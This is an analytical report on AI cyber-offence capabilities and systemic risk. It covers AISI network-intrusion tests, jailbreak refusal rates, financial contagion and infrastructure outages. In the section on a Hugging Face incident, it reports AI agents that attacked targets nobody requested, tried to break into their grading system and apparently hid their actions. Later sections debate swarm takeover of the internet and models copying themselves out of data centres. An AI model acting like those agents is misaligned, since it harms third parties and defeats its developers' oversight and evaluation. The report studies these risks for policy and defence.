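| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
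| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. The test network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who could pay for more processing might have done better.

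The May figures in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) come from small samples. With only ten attempts each time, a rise from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is still informative, because even one full run proves that a model can complete it.

Zero Energy was a much harder test. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier networks for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, representing an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's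 median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence of a high success rate even though the sample is small. If its true success rate were 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build their own tools, which was new in its tests. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

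### What the test conditions left out

The most important limit on the result is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. In a median run, an alert team would have had 15 hours to notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines. A model might also behave more cautiously if it expected somebody to be watching, and AISI's test cannot show how well it would do then.

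A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no passwords but began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The test therefore measures their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get into one. That limitation is only modestly reassuring for an organisation whose staff passwords have already leaked. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

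Other differences from real life made the test easier in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. They had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows only that a model can do at least that much.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. The results still show what the models can do, but people using the public versions should find it harder to get that help. OpenAI added tighter safeguards at launch and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has vetted and continues to monitor. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get round its safeguards,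 up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That improvement cuts the failure rate from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI places more restrictions on accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. The safeguards also apply only to models that OpenAI runs on its own computers.

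### Harder targets

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest category. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI judged that Zero Energy supports the rating, and the result relates mainly to the second criterion.

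Evidence on the first route is weaker. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, in challenges graded from Easy to Elite. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. However, GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that the grades are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The models may therefore be closer to solving Elite challenges than their scores of zero suggest.

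A test by the American consultancy Booz Allen also found that models did worse on genuine flaws than on artificial ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that models scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. All nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of working software. One examined the right component but decided it was safe. Booz Allen concluded that real-world ability trails test scores, which gives defenders time. Its report is inconsistent, however, because according to the same passage, Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw and Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Zero Energy also weakens the general argument, since AISI had planted no route there.

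### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in it before attackers had a comparable tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Sceptics suspected that claims about Mythos Preview were exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and its release caused no catastrophe. To check, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the earlier comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos, and others used tests so easy that both models got near the maximum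 score.

These tests mostly measure exploitation. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several earlier AI tools had already checked the code.

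The curl result is encouraging for defenders. It suggests that a program can have few findable flaws left if enough people search it first, but most programs get less attention than curl does.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, cites METR's investigation and writes that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. He writes that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the agents tried to break into the system that was grading their work. He adds that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

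Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that the agents were taking part in a hacking test before release, with their safety filters off. It is unsurprising that they attacked something, but worrying that they left the exercise and launched a coordinated attack on a real company. In a September brief on the incident, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found that current agents can set themselves dangerous intermediate goals, organise into hierarchies and try to hide what they have done, according to Wright (2026) in *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. The panel described the probability of losing control of such systems as uncertain, but the possible harm as severe enough to justify much more attention.

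The incident showed that a developer can lose track of what its own agents are attacking, which matters because most plans for preventing misuse assume that the developer is in control of its agents. But the small economic cost is weak evidence of how much damage such a group of agents could do to many organisations at once. OpenAI has stated that Astra was not involved, so the incident also predates the models that solved Zero Energy.

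### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei, who has a commercial stake in the debate, thought the incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large number of hijacked computers under one controller). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and he used the forecast to argue for slower AI development. His 6-to-12-month window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

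Security specialists objected at once, and Johnson (2026) collects several replies in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called the forecast "not a credible warning". He said Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines, or how the botnet would survive and escape the police. Martin also complained that the scenario assumed no monitoring.

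Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that there is no chance one of Anthropic's best models could copy itself out and run freely on ordinary computers. Tait's reason was that the most capable models run on extremely expensive, specialised machines that are found almost only in data centres. Tait was replying to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who had claimed that humans could not unplug such a model because it would spread to thousands of machines.

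Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent break-ins seriously, but objects to the leap from "AI can hack everything" to "AI will control everything" and then to human extinction. He thinks people are using cyber security as an excuse for arguments about doom, when they should be hardening their systems.

The Zero Energy result weakens part of Ciaran Martin's case. Two models have now found their own way through a hardened network in every completed run, whereas in September it was still reasonable to doubt that agents would do this. The result fills one gap in the mechanism, because a swarm would need to devise new attacks itself when the known ones failed.

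The result also weakens the argument that cost will restrain AI attacks. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an AI swarm has a "leash" that older botnets lacked, because somebody must keep paying for its computing. But at $168 each, breaking into 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. Holding the networks would cost extra, and the price would rise if defenders fought back, but the sum is too small to be a barrier by itself.

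Martin's other objections still apply. Zero Energy was one network with nobody watching it, so the result doesn't show whether thousands of break-ins could go unnoticed. A botnet also has to survive after its victims start cleaning their machines and the police start looking for whoever controls it, and AISI didn't test whether the models could keep their access. Nor does skill at breaking into one kind of network guarantee success against all the others. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says a single takeover is hard to picture because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies.

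Tait's point still holds, but it addresses a different claim. A swarm could control hijacked computers remotely while the model stayed in a data centre. Its need for that hardware would not guarantee safety, but it would leave the swarm vulnerable, because the company that owns the data centre could cut it off if it noticed the swarm. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to assume that it would notice.

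Guerrero-Saade is right that a successful hack is a long way from human extinction, but Amodei's forecast does not depend on extinction. An attack much smaller than a takeover of the whole internet could also do great damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The critics have made the literal forecast look unlikely, at least for 2027, but most of their arguments do not apply to a smaller attack of this kind.

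### What attackers have done so far

Reports of real attacks using AI have risen rapidly from a low base. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 attacks since January 2023 with stated or credibly suspected use of AI. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the 2026 total would reach about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

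The people who run the tracker warn that they are counting published reports, which show "what got noticed and written up". Some of the increase may come from companies and journalists looking harder for AI. The tracker may also miss attacks, because victims often keep quiet and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer. The tracker grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

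A count of incidents also does not measure damage, because a failed attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive and a successful break-in at a large company each count as one entry. The figures therefore cannot show whether losses have grown as fast as the number of reports.

The tracker's record of how much of the work AI did is more revealing. In all 27 cases from 2024, AI assisted a human. It did the attack work itself, with or without some human direction, in 13 of 80 cases (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) so far in 2026. Anthropic described an early example, a campaign against roughly 30 organisations that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a frontier model ran most of the intrusion, and the targets included large technology companies and government agencies. Over the whole period, though, AI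 ran the attack on its own in only 25 cases.

British officials changed their account over the autumn. In September they had not seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches that software makers were issuing. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November there was still no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting most of the newly discovered flaws.

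*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) covers a November announcement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that supports both sides of the argument. Organisations in several sectors reported attacks by AI agents running on ready-made software that security testers had originally written for defensive work. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The agents were fast, thorough and cheap. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity was easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agency cautioned that future tools might be harder to detect.

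In tests, the best models invent their own attacks on hardened networks, while real attackers mostly use cheaper models to find poorly secured systems. People who think the risk is modest can fairly point to what real attackers are doing now. But this is less reassuring about the future, because criminals have little reason to use better tools while easy targets remain.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

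Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Both sides can use AI to find flaws almost equally well. A company could have run GPT-6.2 Astra on a network like Zero Energy for the same $168 and learned about the weak route before any intruder did. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of such testing in under three weeks.

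Fixing flaws is slower, because a software maker has to write a patch and check that it breaks nothing, and then each customer has to install it. A hospital may have to wait until it can take a machine out of use, and some old equipment gets no patches at all. The number of flaws to patch is also rising. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers worldwide, had received patches for more than a thousand in a month. Each patch helps customers who install it promptly, but it can also help attackers target those who don't, because it shows where to look.

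Patches from suppliers cannot solve every problem, because only the organisation concerned can correct a forgotten password or a badly configured server. Zero Energy is a warning because experts had reviewed its design and the models still got through.

Defenders could in principle hand the repairs and the monitoring to AI as well. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. One reason is that a defending agent that makes a mistake might disconnect a hospital's own records, whereas an attacking agent's mistake wastes only a little money. Some early results are promising. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper by Alias Robotics, which develops automated security tools, reports that attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55%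 when the company's software closed routes and changed rules during an attack. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, and the range is wide. Still, the result fits the suspicion that an undefended test such as Zero Energy overstates what an agent could do against opponents who respond.

Tests also cover attack more than defence. Only one of the roughly fifteen tests that Epoch AI combined was explicitly about defence. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence how fast AI attackers are improving, but they can say much less about whether defenders are keeping up.

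The number of experienced responders also limits defence. In *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, Hogg (2026) reports that Greg Davison, a security specialist, spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies under attack and found that the response firms he tried to bring in were full. One account proves little about the whole industry, but a shortage would be expected if attacks rose suddenly, because attackers can run more copies of an agent at short notice and nobody can train experienced responders that quickly. A shortage would not by itself show that many breaches at once could stop essential services.

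Early access to the best models is meant to give defenders a head start. It lasts until attackers get something equally good, which they may do by bypassing a commercial model's safeguards, buying access from illegal resellers or downloading an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen several attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the head start over open-weight models at 6-7 months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

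Mythos Preview was released to its first users on 7 April, so that lag would have put similar abilities within anyone's reach between early October and early November. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began at about the same time, and the agency named cheap, capable open models as one cause. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because ready-made attack software also became widely available.

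If the same lag holds, a downloadable model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, could appear around May or June 2027. Its users could remove its safeguards, as AISI did for its test, and no company could cut off their access. An organisation that installs patches within weeks and searches its own network with the best available model could close many of the attack routes before then, but one that takes a year to patch would still be exposed.

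## Could many breaches at once stop the services a society depends on?

A break-in at one bank or hospital mostly harms that organisation and its customers. Simultaneous break-ins can stop a whole service if nobody else can take over the work and the victims cannot restore their systems before people run short of money, power or care. Attacks and accidents have already disabled thousands of organisations within hours, but long outages with no substitute are much rarer, and no cyber incident has yet caused a financial crisis.

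### A hundred institutions and one component

Suppose each of a hundred institutions has a 1% chance of failing in any year, so that one fails in an average year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k institutions fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k institutions from a hundred. Adding up the results for every k from 10 to 100 gives the chance that ten or more fail in the same year, which is about 1 in 13 million.

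Now suppose all hundred use the same login software, which also has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and they fail only when it does. The average is still one failure a year, but the failures are perfectly correlated, so all hundred fail at once.

A record of past incidents can be misleading. The independent institutions would suffer at least one failure in 63% of years, and those with the shared software in only 1%. Someone who watched both groups for a decade would probably conclude that the group with the shared software was safer.

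| Arrangement of 100 institutions | Average failures a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% risk each | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One shared component, 1% risk | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two components with 50 users each, 1% risk each | 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| One shared component, 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Independent, 3% risk each | 3 | 1 in 1,100 | Practically zero |

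Splitting the institutions between two unrelated components makes a large failure twice as likely but a total failure a hundred times less likely. This is worthwhile if the institutions still working can serve the other half's customers.

The last row matters because AI could make successful attacks more common even among institutions that share nothing. If each institution's risk rises from 1% to 3%, the average number of failures only triples, but the chance of ten or more in one year rises more than 11,000-fold.

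Real institutions fall somewhere between independence and complete dependence on one component. Attackers also choose their targets, and an attacker who can search any program for flaws has good reason to start with one that a hundred institutions use. This is the central argument of *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026). They worry less about new kinds of attack than about how quickly AI could find and exploit the same weakness in many places.

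### Shared software, clouds and suppliers

Most organisations build their systems partly from components that others use too. Operating systems such as Windows are the obvious example. Open-source libraries, free code that programmers copy into their own products, are less visible, and a flaw in one library can end up in thousands of programs. Most EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers. However, these registers may miss components further down the supply chain, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole.

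A firm that finds and reports a flaw in shared code bears the cost, while everyone who uses the code benefits. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) therefore expect firms to invest too little in looking for such flaws and call for coordinated scanning.

Cloud computing adds to the concentration, because many organisations rent their computers from the same few companies. But a large provider can afford better security than a small bank and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. In the table's row for a shared component that is ten times safer, the average number of failures falls by nine-tenths, yet ten or more failures in one year are still about 13,000 times as likely as with independent institutions. Moving to the cloud can therefore reduce ordinary losses and still make an extreme loss more likely.

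Specialist suppliers create similar dependence when they run payroll, card payments or patient records for many clients. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), 48% of the data breaches in the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report involved a third party, though that figure doesn't show how many spread to several clients. UK Finance (2026), the British banking industry's trade body, points out that a supplier can also cause an outage without losing control of any system, by shutting down a shared service as a precaution. All the firms that rely on the service then lose it at once.

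Repairs can also cause correlated failures. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, argued in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AI could become a source of systemic risk even if nobody misused it, because firms would have to install far more patches much faster, and hurried patches cause errors and outages (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that the number of critical flaws newly published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that growth in the software industry and in the number of security researchers also affects the count.

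Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage. A bank that installs 1,000 patches a year then has about a 10% chance of at least one such outage, and a bank that installs 5,000 has a 39% chance. Testing each patch for longer would reduce this risk, but it would also give attackers more time to exploit the flaw it fixes.

### From a breach to a solvency scare

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) lists the main links between a cyberattack and a financial crisis. If attackers breach several banks, or a supplier the banks share, and payments stop, a bank that was counting on incoming payments must find cash elsewhere. This is a liquidity strain, meaning the bank owns enough to cover its debts but has too little cash on hand.

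The bank sells bonds to raise cash. If many banks sell the same bonds at once, the price falls and every holder's bonds are worth less, including those of banks that nobody attacked. Depositors and lenders then doubt whether some banks are solvent (own more than they owe), and they withdraw more money.

A simplified example shows how an attack that destroys no assets can ruin a bank. The bank has $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in bonds and $50 billion in loans. It owes its depositors $93 billion, which leaves $7 billion of capital to absorb losses. Depositors withdraw $20 billion, so the bank uses up its cash and must sell bonds to raise the other $10 billion. If forced sales across the market have pushed bond prices down by 20%, the bank's bonds have lost $8 billion in value. That loss is larger than its capital, so at market prices the bank is insolvent.

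Central banks can usually stop this sequence by lending cash against the bonds, so that banks don't have to sell them. They did so on a huge scale in 2008. But loans can't restore lost records, so if attackers have changed or erased account balances, a bank may have plenty of cash and still not know whom to pay. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite data across the financial infrastructure, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. In that scenario, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trust their balances could withdraw their money on a large scale.

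Real events have reached only the early links in the IMF's chain. The euro payment failure of February 2025 delayed payments, but engineers restored the service the same evening. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites two studies of actual attacks. Kotidis and Schreft found that an attack on a technology supplier to banks can disrupt payments and leave banks short of cash. Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas linked attacks on small American banks to deposit withdrawals. These studies support the links from breach to halted payments and from breach to lost confidence. No cyberattack has yet set off the later links, forced sales and fears of insolvency, though both occur in ordinary financial crises.

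Banco de España concludes that a systemic episode would take simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on several banks or on suppliers that many banks use. The ESRB is more concerned about repeated outages, which it argues could make the system look fragile and prompt customers to move their money, even if engineers repaired each one quickly.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

NotPetya, the most destructive cyberattack so far, began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Hackers whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military intelligence had taken control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian firms used. They used it to deliver malicious code that scrambled a computer's files and spread to other machines on the same network. The code exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from infected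 machines, which let it enter patched ones. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not restore their files.

The code spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of companies that did business there, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, a severe loss for the victims but only about 0.01% of world output that year. The code seriously disrupted Ukrainian banks, but no international banking crisis followed.

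Three things limited the harm. The code spread mainly within and between connected company networks, so organisations without a link to a victim were fairly safe. Maersk's staff kept most of the cargo moving by hand while technicians reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk was also lucky that one copy of the directory that controlled access to its network survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine. It lost nearly all of its many other copies because they were connected to the same network and so exposed to the same attack.

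On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but large organisations owned many of them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some banks' customers could not log in. The ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

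CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them one by one. Most machines were working again within about a week. Recovery was fairly quick because CrowdStrike knew the cause, could publish a fix and had not destroyed any data. An attacker with the same access could have erased files, hidden the cause and attacked again during the repairs.

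No machine infected another in the CrowdStrike outage, so in cascade terms R was close to zero. The failure was global because the same faulty update went to computers around the world. NotPetya also began with a shared software update, from M.E.Doc, but then spread between machines inside company networks. Neither event involved AI, but both are evidence of how failures spread and how organisations recover, whatever tools an attacker uses. They show that one update can disable organisations on several continents in a day, and that banking, shipping and medicine can lose many computers for days without collapsing.

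### Power, water and hospitals

Physical services differ from banking because people can often run the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Manual operation works only if the equipment is undamaged and the company still has staff who know how to run it without computers.

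Water supply is divided among many local utilities, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically gain access to the others. But the utilities may buy the same equipment. In late 2023, a group that the US government linked to Iran took over one brand of controller at several American water utilities, in many cases because the owners had kept the factory password. The water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched to manual operation and kept the water flowing.

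Hospitals have more trouble working without computers because doctors need test results and lists of medicines. They can also run out of money. In February 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processed about 15 billion American medical transactions a year. Pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance, and payments to hospitals and clinics stopped. The parent company, UnitedHealth, advanced them about $9 billion while it rebuilt the service. Much as in the first steps of the IMF's chain, a breach at a common supplier halted payments and caused a shortage of cash. Emergency lending then stopped the chain. If several such suppliers were breached at once, there might be no parent company rich enough to lend that much.

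These services also depend on one another. The IMF warns that finance relies on some of the same digital infrastructure as energy, telecommunications and public services. A bank with intact records cannot make payments if its telephone lines and power fail, and a power company cannot coordinate repairs without working communications.

### What the financial authorities concluded

In May 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement. They judged that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at higher speed and lower cost. They told firms to fix flaws faster, manage the risks from suppliers and prepare to recover quickly, but stressed that these expectations were not new. In July the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded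 that advances in AI had increased the risks to financial stability (Bank of England, *FPC Summary and Record*, 2026).

The ESRB's board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) said that no fully effective framework existed for containing the risk if many institutions were hit together. The board expects AI to strengthen defences gradually over the next few years, with higher risk until then. The European Central Bank asked the largest banks for action plans by 31 October.

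In August, the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities urged financial firms and supervisors to act quickly on AI cyber risks, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports. On 28 August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. He warned that AI could undermine confidence across whole markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He also urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or in technology they share.

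These warnings are not fully independent. Bailey heads the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, and national central banks sit on the ESRB's board. Most of the authorities also relied on the same few tests of the same models. The warnings show that financial officials take the mechanism seriously, but they are not six separate measurements of the risk.

There are few estimates of how likely such a crisis is. The ESRB wrote three hypothetical scenarios and said it was not implying any likelihood for them. In the mildest, criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms, one bank fails, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks for years without interrupting any service. In the most severe, a state attacks payment and settlement systems together, spreads false information to increase alarm, and leaks its AI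 model so that criminals can join in. The ESRB assumes that the backup arrangements fail here, so the scenario illustrates how a crisis might unfold but is not evidence that the backups would fail.

Estimates of the possible loss also assume that the attack succeeds. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, modelled a major attack on a payment system and put the cost to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years, hundreds of times the cost of NotPetya. The gap is a reason to doubt that past losses show how bad the worst case could be, but modelling a hypothetical attack does not show how probable it is.

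Stress tests could reduce the uncertainty. The Bank of England already tests how the financial system would cope with a cyberattack, and it is adding AI scenarios. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the new tests will probably focus more on disruption at many firms at once and on failures that spread through technology suppliers. A test that lets each bank assume the others are working normally would miss the danger in the shared-component example.

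### Are the banks prepared?

In April, after a meeting about Mythos, a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that Britain's financial industry was "prepared" for the challenges of frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). By July the Bank was considering whether the current recovery standard was still adequate. Both positions could be reasonable, because a bank may have good plans for its own failure but none for its main supplier and competitors failing at the same time. Outsiders cannot easily check how prepared each firm is, because supervisors keep the details of its defences confidential.

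History partly supports the confident view. In 2024 the IMF found that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns*, 2024), after decades of attacks on banks. In spring 2026 Banco de España likewise found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos, and it advised against alarmist interpretations. But the public knew little about Mythos at the time beyond Anthropic's own claims. A good record is also weaker evidence when failures are correlated. For example, institutions that share a component with a 1% chance of failing each year have an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without a failure.

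Specialised software offers some protection. In May the IMF observed that closed programs built for the financial industry are harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders cannot read them. If each bank's program is different, a flaw in one doesn't expose the others. The IMF expected this protection to erode quickly. A month later, Adrian and colleagues noted that advanced models can find flaws even in old and specialised code that few human attackers understand. Such programs also usually run on common operating systems, so they are a better defence against an attacker who wants to alter one bank's accounts than against one who wants to switch off many banks' computers.

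Bailey listed other limits in July, including the cost of using the best models at scale and restrictions on who could access them. The cost has since fallen sharply, to $168 for a typical takeover of AISI's hardest practice network. The restrictions still matter, but only until attackers can download an equally capable model.

Preparing for recovery is useful whether or not these limits last. Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks into sealed sections, so that an intruder who enters one cannot reach the rest. The Bank of England is considering whether to set higher expectations for the most important systems. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated place. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service, such as basic payments, while the main system is down. The stand-in helps only if it doesn't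 share the flaw that disabled the main system.

Simultaneous breaches also slow recovery, because victims compete for the same specialists. Suppose a country has 20 teams that can each rebuild one organisation in ten days. If five organisations fail, all are working again after ten days. If a hundred fail together, the last ones wait until day 50, even though no single breach is worse. A hospital that could manage for ten days on paper records might not manage for 50, and a bank's customers might not be able to wait that long for their wages.

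## Could AI make conflicts start sooner or grow faster?

A government whose payment system or power grid fails has to restore the service, work out who was responsible and decide whether to retaliate. AI could raise the risk of war in such a crisis, or in one that doesn't involve computers, in four ways. It could leave leaders less time to decide, give them advice that favours force, make them fear that their nuclear weapons are vulnerable, or lead them to attack before a rival pulls too far ahead. Armed forces already use AI to find targets, and there is good evidence that it speeds up fighting. The evidence that it makes wars start or spread comes mostly from simulations.

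### Less time to decide

Escalation makes a conflict more violent, wider or harder to stop. Suppose one country uses AI to spot threats and plan strikes within minutes. Its opponent has to expect an attack at shorter notice, so it shortens its own deliberations or gives commanders and software advance authority to respond. The first country may mistake these changes for preparations to attack. If a sensor then fails or a missile goes astray, neither side has much time to discover the mistake.

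Losing a few minutes can have a large effect. Suppose officials need ten minutes on average to expose a false alarm, and are equally likely to succeed in any given minute. The chance that they are still fooled after t minutes is e^(−t/10), which is 14% if they have 20 minutes before they must respond and 61% if they have five.

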